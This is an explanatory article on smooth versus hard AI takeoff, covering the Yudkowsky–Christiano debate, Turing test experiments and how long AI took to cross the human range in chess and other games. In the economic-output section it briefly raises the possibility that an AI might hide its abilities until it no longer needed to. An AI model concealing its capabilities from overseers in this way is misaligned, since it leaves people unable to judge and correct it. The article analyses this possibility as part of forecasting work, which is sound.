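# Smooth versus hard takeoff: whether AI passes human level gradually or in a jump

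## What smooth and hard takeoff mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means the transition from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. People who expect this transition disagree about how gradual it will be. In a smooth takeoff, which some writers call continuous, soft, gradual or slow, AI improves through many intermediate systems, each modestly more capable than the last. In a hard, or discontinuous, takeoff, a single step brings as much progress as many years at the earlier rate.

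Whether takeoff is smooth or hard determines how much warning people get. Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that in a smooth takeoff, it will become obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. Researchers can study systems slightly below human level while governments catch up, but many companies and states will steer the process, with the usual confusion. In his account of a hard takeoff, the methods for keeping AI under control have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system controls the whole process.

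The start and end of a takeoff are both vague. "Human level" is an awkward term for machines that can be far above people at one skill and below them at another, and writers put the starting point in different places. The end point, superintelligence, is easier to define, at least in theory. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a superintelligence as a system that beats the best human at basically every cognitive task, by twice the gap between the best human and the median one. On a test where the median person scores 50 and the best person scores 80, it would score 140.

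### Four separate questions

The simplest thing to ask about a takeoff is how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists his three classes: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. (A takeoff of three weeks has no home in this scheme.) Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. He reasoned from a simple equation:

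rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to get an improvement out of a given effort. Bostrom expected effort to grow once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and AI would take over more of the work. He expected recalcitrance to fall at about the same time. Since the rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, improvement would get faster and faster. The guide's author did not think the argument held. He or she considered its most controversial step to be the assumption that, soon after human level, growth turns explosive or AI starts to drive most of its own improvement. Even if Bostrom was right about everything, the equation does not imply a jump, since effort and difficulty can both change gradually and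 the whole transition can still be over in a week.

Whether the path has jumps is a different question from how long it takes. "Continuous" is a slightly unfortunate word here, since nobody in this debate intends its exact mathematical meaning. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that even a hard takeoff can be drawn as a continuous function, by zooming in until the jump becomes a slope. The relevant measure is the size of a step compared with the trend before it.

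Two invented curves show the difference. Suppose AI is scored on a scale where 100 is human level and 200 is far above it, and progress has been ten points a year. A laboratory then starts finishing a new system every week. The first adds a fifth of a point, which matches the old rate, and each week's gain is 5% larger than the last. Starting from 100, the score passes 200 in week 67, about fifteen months later. The last step is the largest, at five points, or half a year of progress at the old rate. This is a smooth takeoff because nobody could name the week in which it happened, though it would still be frighteningly quick to live through.

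Suppose instead that AI improves by two points a year. It reaches 100, and fifteen years later it reaches 130. Then somebody finds a missing idea, and the next system scores 170, a gain that would have taken twenty years at the earlier rate. Progress then returns to two points a year, and AI reaches 200 after another fifteen years. This takeoff is hard because it includes a jump, but it is also slow on Bostrom's scale because it takes thirty years.

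Whether progress looks gradual also depends on which quantity people graph. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at a tenth of a point and triples every year, at a time when people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the visible result is a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, although the rate of progress is the same. He uses the example to make sense of an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky's objection is that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know which quantity to graph, without looking gradual at the time on any measure they care about.

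Smoothness is different from predictability, though people often confuse the two. In the first invented world, no step was large, but a forecaster who extended the years of ten-point progress in a straight line would have predicted about 113 for week 67 and been wrong by almost ninety points. Jumps are sometimes predictable, as when a company trains a much stronger system and announces that it will release it to the public in March. Extrapolation can fail even when progress is smooth, which is one reason to monitor AI progress directly as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends frequent monitoring that can detect discontinuities, and singles out the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early indicator.

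Finally, smooth and hard takeoff differ in whether the economy shows the takeoff while it is happening. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, the main advocate of the smooth view, proposed a test of this, which Alexander quotes. He predicts that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano is thus predicting that the world economy will spend some years growing several times faster than it has in living memory before it grows faster still. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because the test would rule out almost nothing if the two could overlap. Any year in which output doubles sits inside some four-year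 stretch in which output at least doubles, as long as the economy does not shrink in the rest of that stretch.

The test is valuable because it is specific enough to bet on, but it measures economic output, which can differ from what AI is able to do. Yudkowsky gives the example of self-driving cars. A government can keep a working car off the road for years, so the technology could exist well before superintelligence and add almost nothing to growth. He also raises the possibility that an AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. In either case, AI capabilities could rise smoothly while measured economic growth did not change at first and then jumped.

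### Why "slow takeoff" is a bad name

For years, people usually called Christiano's view "slow takeoff". The blogger Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), admits to having long assumed, as the name suggests, that it meant a takeoff that takes longer by the calendar. The view doesn't imply this, and Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff may well come sooner. If useful AI arrives early and in stages, each stage helps to build the next. A sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end, so progress until then continues at its ordinary pace.

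This confusion could do harm outside the forums where it started. A minister who hears that experts expect a slow takeoff will reasonably conclude that there is plenty of time. One commenter on Raemon's post thought slow takeoff was a reason for optimism because people could fix things as AI gradually grew stronger. Whether they could depends on how many months each stage lasts, which the word "smooth" doesn't specify. Raemon proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

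### How the debate developed

The idea behind the hard view is older than these terms. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in the essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a successor better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion."

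In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in front of thousands of blog readers. Alexander, who was one of them, recalls that Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention helps people make the next and the world changes over decades, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would bring it to superintelligence in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one started counting. Hanson's expectation that the first human-like AIs would be human brains copied into computers has aged badly, because machine learning has since moved much faster than brain copying.

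Christiano (2018) took over the gradualist side with *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018, which argued for a continuous acceleration spread over many groups rather than a breakthrough within a small one. His main argument was that working out how to make a slightly worse version of a technology is easier than working out how to make the technology itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. He added that a slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI would already transform the world. Responses followed within a week. *AI takeoff*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists Katja Grace's *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* on 26 February and a set of comments from Yudkowsky's side on 1 March.

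Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question in 2021, over several posts and then for some hours in a chat channel. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky compared advanced AI to the atomic bomb, which a country either has or does not have, and to the passage from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in the brain came with an immense change in ability. Christiano maintained that slightly worse versions would come first. They did not reach agreement, but their views were closer than the labels suggest, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Both expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful, quite possibly within a few years of reaching human level. They disagreed about whether weaker systems would already have transformed the world by the time the strongest one arrived.

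### Who holds which view now

Later forecasters have mostly tried to estimate the speed of a continuous takeoff, and their estimates are fast. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but too steep to ski down safely. Davidson's takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's terms and slow in the older usage of the forums.

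Some people who expect superhuman AI soon still expect progress towards it to be continuous. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, became famous for the early date in its title, but it describes progress that speeds up over time rather than jumping. In the scenario, AI software already improves one and a half times as fast in early 2026 as it would with people working alone. AI comes close to automating all coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows about a year later, with each generation of systems helping to build the next. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gave his own estimates in the AXRP interview of August 2026. His median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and his 80th percentile was ten years or a little more. He also said that he finds slower takeoffs plausible.

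*AI 2027* also shows why a single label is inadequate. Its path is continuous in capability, but it is probably a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because AI transforms research in 2027 and begins to transform industry in 2028, which leaves little room for output to double over four fairly calm years first. These descriptions don't conflict, since one is about capability and the other is about economic output. Some of the dispute is therefore about words, but Sarma and colleagues found that people who use the same definitions still disagree substantially about timelines and risk, even when they have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

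One testable claim of the smooth view is that AI will pass human level in general gradually, with no particular day on which it happens. The Turing test is a precedent. In 1950 Turing proposed judging machines by whether a person conversing in writing could tell them from a human. For decades, people treated passing this test as the mark of real machine intelligence, but when machines did pass it, the event drew little notice.

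The other claim is about the end of the transition, when AI would be able to work alone on a task of any length. Researchers track progress towards this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI will probably complete. The time horizon could keep growing indefinitely while every AI still failed more often than it succeeded at tasks of some length, in which case AI would keep getting closer to unlimited autonomy without reaching it.

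## How the Turing test was passed without a decisive moment

The British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), based his test on a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them written questions to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Researchers have since settled on a simpler form, in which a judge exchanges text messages with one person and one machine and then says which is the person.

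Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questions. Many people have taken this to mean that a machine passes once it fools 30% of its judges. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI models that imitate particular individuals, treats the figure as a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, and Turing's text supports that reading. His standard for the game itself was that the machine should cause as many mistakes as the man did.

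Turing was more cautious in a BBC radio discussion of January 1952, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* He said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He also replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that gives many verdicts. Within two years, Turing had described an easy test that he expected machines to pass around 2000 and a hard one that he did not expect them to pass before 2052.

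### From ELIZA to GPT-4

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. The program played a psychotherapist by picking key words out of what the user typed and answering with stock phrases. It failed the Turing test, but some users believed it was really analysing them and asked for time alone with it, as *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (Communications of the ACM) recounts. The tendency to see a mind in a simple program is now called the "ELIZA effect". Researchers still include ELIZA in Turing test experiments to check that the judges are paying attention.

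For three decades, the yearly Loebner Prize set chatbots against a panel of expert judges. The organisers never awarded the grand prize, and the contest ended in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023). In June 2014, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass the test, in a different contest. Goostman had fooled 10 of 30 judges, Communications of the ACM reported. Within days, a blog post titled *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) rejected the claim.

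The chatbot Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which made its poor answers easier to excuse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, recalls asking it whether it read *The New Yorker*. It replied that it read so many books that it couldn't remember which ones. It was usually out of its depth, and then it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke. Marcus thinks it contributed nothing of lasting value to AI.

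Turing tests of large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing, began in 2023. More than 1.5 million people played an online version in which they chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a model. When the partner was a model, they guessed correctly only 60% of the time. Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, doubted that the result meant much, because two minutes is short, players had to convince their partners that they were human while judging them, and the experiment didn't include ELIZA as a check on whether players were trying.

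Their own 2023 experiment gave judges up to five minutes with a single partner, across 4,730 games. The outcome depended heavily on the prompt, the written instructions that tell a model how to behave. OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced judges that it was human in 50% of games with its best prompt and in 6% with its worst (though it played only 18 games with the worst). ELIZA's success rate was 22%, higher than that of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, with any prompt tested. Real people convinced judges in only 66% of games.

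Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, then ran a more controlled version with 500 paid participants. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of conversations, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and actual people in 67%. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass for GPT-4 because the judges did no better than chance at detecting it. Slashdot spread the news under the headline *GPT-4 Has Passed the Turing Test, Researchers Claim*. GPT-4 did not quite pass by Turing's relative standard, since it was still clearly less convincing than a person. But people who only read a conversation are easier to fool than people who take part in it. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed transcripts of such tests to new judges, who did worse than chance.

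### The three-party experiment of 2025

In all these experiments, the judge talked to one partner at a time and compared it with their own idea of a human. Turing's game has three players, which is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person. Judges in earlier three-party tests had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

In spring 2025, Jones and Bergen released *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which reports a three-party experiment. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), followed in May 2026. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. In each round, the judge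 had five minutes to question a person and a machine, shown side by side on a split screen.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some facts about the game and recent news. The persona prompt also gave it a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had settled on this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played only with the minimal prompt. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

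| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models passed with the persona. Without it, they did not pass among the undergraduates. The undergraduates were harder to fool throughout, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots. Judges who were guessing would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time, so its low score shows that they could tell some machines from people.

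Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and the real person in only 27%. A perfect copy of a person would have scored 50%, so the judges must have noticed some difference between the two witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Jones and Bergen explain this by how judges decide. A judge compares each witness with an idea of how people write and an idea of how AI writes, and either idea can be wrong. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. People also differ in how human they seem to a stranger, so a machine wins most of its games if it matches the judges' expectations better than most people do. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

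One of the judges' more reliable reasons for deciding that a witness was human was that the witness did not know something any AI should know. Turing's 1950 sample dialogue includes a similar lapse. When asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred.

### Longer tests, and a test in Finnish

The median five-minute game in the 2025 experiment contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another round with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed length of fifteen minutes, which gave the judges nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, and both passed. ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%. LLaMa and ELIZA each scored about ten percentage points lower than in the five-minute games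 on Prolific, so the extra time may have helped the judges somewhat, but not enough to tell the language models from people reliably.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Turing test designed to be harder to pass. The researchers ran it in Finnish, which makes up much less of the models' training text than English and has an everyday spoken form very different from the written one. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. ChatGPT 5.2 also had to write its own persona prompt, so that its success would depend less on a researcher's skill at prompting. Segersven and Henttonen recorded in advance their prediction that the judges would identify the machine. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 wrongly, and 3 were undecided.

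The judges' favourite clue that they were talking to a human was colloquial Finnish, but they were right in only 2 of the 23 exchanges where they cited it. They didn't know that the model had learned to write the way Finns talk.

The test with 36 Finnish judges is weaker evidence than it looks. A model passed if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier with fewer judges. With only 36, the margin of error is wide enough that Finns in general could be right about two-thirds of the time. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was, which made length less useful to the judges as a clue, and the test did not include ELIZA for comparison.

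None of these experiments tested a current model against trained judges for hours. Jones and Bergen leave that to future work, along with tests that pay judges for correct answers or let them practise with feedback.

### Why the pass has no date

The Turing test is a family of tests that differ in how long the conversation lasts, who judges it, what instructions the machine gets and what score counts as a pass. Goostman passed in 2014 if the pass mark is Turing's 30%. If passing means that judges do no better than chance, a machine passed the two-party test in 2024 and the version beside a real person in 2025. No machine has yet passed the version with expert judges and several hours of questions.

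Whether a program meets Turing's forecast can depend on the judges, even within a single experiment. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 met the forecast on Prolific, where it fooled 42% of the judges, but missed it with the undergraduates, where it fooled 28%. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three points of meeting it on Prolific.

The dates also depend on when somebody runs the experiment. Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024, about eight months before Jones and Bergen reported that it could pass the three-party test. The model could probably have passed at any time in those months if someone had given it the right page of instructions, but nobody knew this.

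Judges change too, and in the 2023 experiment they got better at spotting machines the more games they played. As people come to expect more of AI, they also more readily mistake humans for machines, which Jones and Bergen think is why real people convinced only two thirds of judges in the two-party tests. A machine that passes one year could fail the next because people have learned its habits. In Finland, the judges' outdated picture of AI had the opposite effect. The result also depends on whether the judge is a person. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), which covered six tasks from captioning pictures to conversation, simple AI judges were better than people at telling human answers from machine ones.

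Published accounts were inconsistent about when, or whether, AI had passed the test. BGR's *GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, according to a new study* reported the three-party result in April 2025. More than a year later, BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* presented the same result as new, while adding that an AI had already passed the test early the year before. In March 2026, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, a paper proposing a test with several humans and several AIs, said it was still debated whether language models had reached the threshold.

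### The critics

Marcus considered the 2025 declarations of victory premature. He credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that details of the experiment made it less convincing. Marcus himself objects that fooling untrained people for a few minutes is a low bar, and that a trained judge with hours to spend would be harder to fool. The fifteen-minute and Finnish experiments, both later than his article, address his objection about the short duration but not the one about untrained judges. Turing's forecast, however, specified an "average interrogator", so testing it doesn't require trained judges.

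Marcus also objects that the persona is a trick, and notes that ChatGPT loses to ELIZA without it. GPT-4o trailed ELIZA by only two points, well within chance, but his point stands because even GPT-4.5, given the minimal prompt, did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a model with none would fail by admitting to being an AI. Turing's remarks on the radio in 1952 support them. He said the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", which would cover slang and bad spelling. Still, a model that could work out for itself how to seem human would be more impressive than one that needs a page of directions.

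The objection that matters most for takeoff is that the test never measured intelligence. Marcus calls it a test of human gullibility, and many experts now agree. In October 2025, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers met at the Royal Society in London for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper and concluded that the test should be retired. Marcus, who attended, conceded that language models "pretty arguably" pass it. Jones and Bergen accept part of the criticism. Only 12% of their games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Jones described the test as "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and he and Bergen now think it is better understood as measuring how human a machine seems.

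Some of the disagreement is only about which version of the test to count. When *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader refused to call the result a pass until a model had met much stricter conditions. This reader had tried the online version and identified the human in two questions by asking how many words the question contained. The AI answered eight, but there were nine. Another reader quoted Turing's forecast, which specified five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator. The first reader had not realised that Turing's conditions were so lenient and conceded, but still thought the stricter test would be a better sign of general intelligence.

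### Whether the precedent supports a smooth takeoff

People who cite the Turing test as a precedent argue that a famous threshold passed without much happening, so human-level AI in general may do the same. The reception does seem to have been quiet, although nobody has measured it carefully. Marcus describes a burst of excited posts on social media in 2025. When the journal version came out the following year, The Week covered it in *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), part of a series called "Under the Radar".

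But the quiet reception has good explanations that have nothing to do with how AI improved. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people had already chatted with language models. Specialists had stopped caring about the test long before, and Marcus quotes two who wrote in 1995 that passing it was not a sensible goal for AI. The public had also heard in 2014 and 2024 that the test had been passed. Goostman caused a considerable stir though it involved no advance in AI, and GPT-4.5, a far better system, seems to have caused less. If attention followed ability this loosely, we can't infer from the lack of attention in 2025 whether ability rose smoothly.

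The scores don't form a usable curve, which limits their value as evidence. ELIZA's barely changed, from 22% in 2023 and 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 17% in the longer games, but GPT-3.5's changed a great deal. In 2023, with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 convinced judges in 14% of 28 games. A year later, with an adapted version of that prompt, it convinced them in 50%. The model was a slightly newer version and the judges were different people, but it had hardly become three times as capable. As a result, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on roughly the same instructions fell from 36 points in one experiment, which could be cited as a leap between models, to 4 points in the next, which could be cited as steady progress.

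Changing the prompt affected the results more than most changes of model did. Among the undergraduates, the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by more than 40 percentage points. GPT-5, the newer model, won a smaller share of its games than GPT-4.5 had, though its games were three times as long.

Over a longer period, the record looks more like a jump than a climb, but it is not reliable evidence for hard takeoff either. In the 2023 experiment, even with its best prompt, GPT-3.5 scored slightly below ELIZA, a program almost sixty years older, and within two years GPT-4.5 was beating people. However, these experiments tested nothing between ELIZA and GPT-3.5. Systems with equal scores can also differ greatly in ability. GPT-4o with the minimal prompt scored about the same as ELIZA, though GPT-4o can write software and ELIZA cannot. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* found that scores on imitation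 tests had very little to do with scores on the usual measures of AI performance. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of that study, with 72,191 tests, in October as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*.

The spread of dates is somewhat better evidence for the smooth view. If a single new model had jumped from hopeless to far beyond human at conversation, it would have passed every version of the test at once. Instead, models passed the easier versions before the harder ones, which suggests that each step in ability was smaller than the gap between the easiest version and the hardest. This evidence is only suggestive, because the order in which researchers ran the experiments accounts for some of the spread. Still, it gives a reason to expect that other broad thresholds, which also come in many versions, will lack a single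 date.

However, the Turing test is a precedent only up to human level, which is about where a takeoff starts. Once a machine is as convincing as a person, a higher score means only that it fits the judges' expectations better. A system far more intelligent than any human would have to hide most of its ability in order to do well on the test, much as today's models have to pretend not to know things.

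Conversations in the Turing test do not build on one another. The game ends after five or fifteen minutes, the judge gives a verdict, and the next game starts afresh. Passing did not make the models better at the test. In research and engineering, by contrast, each result becomes the starting point for further work. Many proponents of a hard takeoff rely on feedback in which AI improves AI, and the Turing test had no such feedback.

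Mistakes also matter less in a Turing test than in a long piece of work, where an early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. A witness in the test can cover a gap with a joke or a change of subject, and a mistake may even make it seem more human. A model could therefore pass as a person in conversation well before it could do a person's job unsupervised, and its progress at the two need not follow the same curve.

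## How long machines take to cross the human range in a single skill

Games provide a usable curve of AI progress, unlike the Turing test. People and programs play chess under the same rules, so researchers can say roughly when machines became as good as a beginner and when they passed the world champion. The span between these two levels is the *human range* of a skill. People can expect to live with AI of about human ability for a long time if machines usually take decades to cross this range, but there will be no such period if they take a day.

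### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky has long argued that the human range is narrow. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he describes a diagram from his lectures that places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left of a scale of intelligence that extends far to the right, whereas everyday experience suggests a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He reasons that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and at most minor genetic differences, and that a chimpanzee could not tell which was which. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

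In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander explains what the diagram implies for AI. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach that of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and that of Einstein the next day. He had found this convincing until he saw data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace pointed out that chess programs beat better and better players for about four decades before they beat the world champion. Backgammon took about two decades. The clearest cases where machines crossed the human range in years rather than decades were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

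Grace also rejected the argument from anatomy. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slow ones have faults, such as a broken fuel tank, that an afternoon of tinkering would fix. Someone who has built a car from scratch and just got it to two miles an hour would need much longer than an afternoon to turn it into a rocket car. Human brains may differ from one another as the rocket cars do. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so some people will always have more faults in their copy of the brain's design than others, however hard that design was to reach.

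Alexander thinks this leaves too much unexplained, since the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still looks far greater than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. He suggests that brains may be badly suited to chess, so that the average player is like a child who has a powerful computer that only runs Minecraft and must build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. But this doesn't explain driving, which brains are well suited to, because self-driving cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Finally, he suggests that the human range really is enormous, and that humans are as extreme in intelligence as whales are in size.

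Attempts to measure the human range directly give conflicting answers. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites a 1960s experiment on picking the odd object out of a series. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The human range, from the children to the best humans, was nearly as wide as the gap between the children and the monkeys. Another participant cites work from 1935 in which, on abilities with an absolute scale, the best and worst of a thousand people often differed only by a factor of two or three.

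Differences in training probably explain some of the conflict. A commenter on Grace's article argued that the best chess players may just be much better trained than everyone else, in which case four decades of progress in chess would be weak evidence of how widely people differ in general intelligence. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's diagram, but it matters less for predicting what AI will be able to do, because AI systems also get much of their skill from training and have to acquire that skill however much people differ in intelligence.

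### Crossing times

AI Impacts later dated several crossings. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace starts with the Bernstein program of 1957, which was the first that could play a complete game and probably played like a beginner. She ends in 2006, when the program Rybka passed the highest human rating. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not prove that it was the stronger player overall. Using that match as the end point gives forty years instead of forty-nine.

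In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could say only that programs had passed beginners by 1987. The group's other estimates cover English draughts, diagnosing diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) from photographs, and classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Korzekwa (2020) examined the same question for StarCraft, a strategy video game.

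| Skill | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | beginner, about 1956 | above the best human, 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | above the best human, 2018 | about 21 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | just below expert | expert | about 10 years |
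| ImageNet | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (quiz show) | weaker champion | above the best champion, 2011 | 2–3 years |

The long crossings were all in games, and the short ones mostly cover only part of the human range. IBM's *Jeopardy!* program, Watson, took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to above that of the best one, but AI Impacts guesses that the full crossing from beginner level would have taken at least a decade. The early dates are also uncertain. The evidence that the 1957 chess program played as well as a beginner is a diagram in a book that gives no source for it.

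### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which a beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The highest rating any human had reached by 2020 was 2882. Ratings predict results. If a player is D points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

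Two players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50%. A player 400 rating points behind can expect 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9%, and a player 400 points ahead can expect 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 91%. A program therefore must gain 800 points to go from 9% to 91% against the same opponent, which takes 16 years at 50 points a year. The next table follows a program improving at that rate, starting 800 points behind an opponent who never improves.

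| Year | Rating difference | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 9% |
| 12 | −200 | 24% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | +200 | 76% |
| 24 | +400 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 99% |

The program's rating rises in a straight line, while its expected score follows an S-shaped curve. In the first year, the expected score rises by about a third of a percentage point, too little to notice. In the year after the program reaches its opponent's level, the score rises by seven points. The opponent would remember a long period of easy wins, a much shorter period of close games, and then repeated defeats, even though the program's rating rose by the same amount every year.

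Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. They kept improving at nearly the same rate afterwards, from 2902 to 3558 by 2020, or about 47 points a year, with no visible change in the curve at human level. The whole human range in chess is more than 2,000 points wide, so a program improving at these rates would take over 40 years to cross it.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which covers 1984 to 2018, found no jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. The only notable jump came in 2008 and was worth four years. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also by AI Impacts, dates what seems to be the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years. Part of the jump came from faster computers, which the Swedish association that keeps the ratings introduced at about the time that a strong new version of the chess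 program Rybka arrived.

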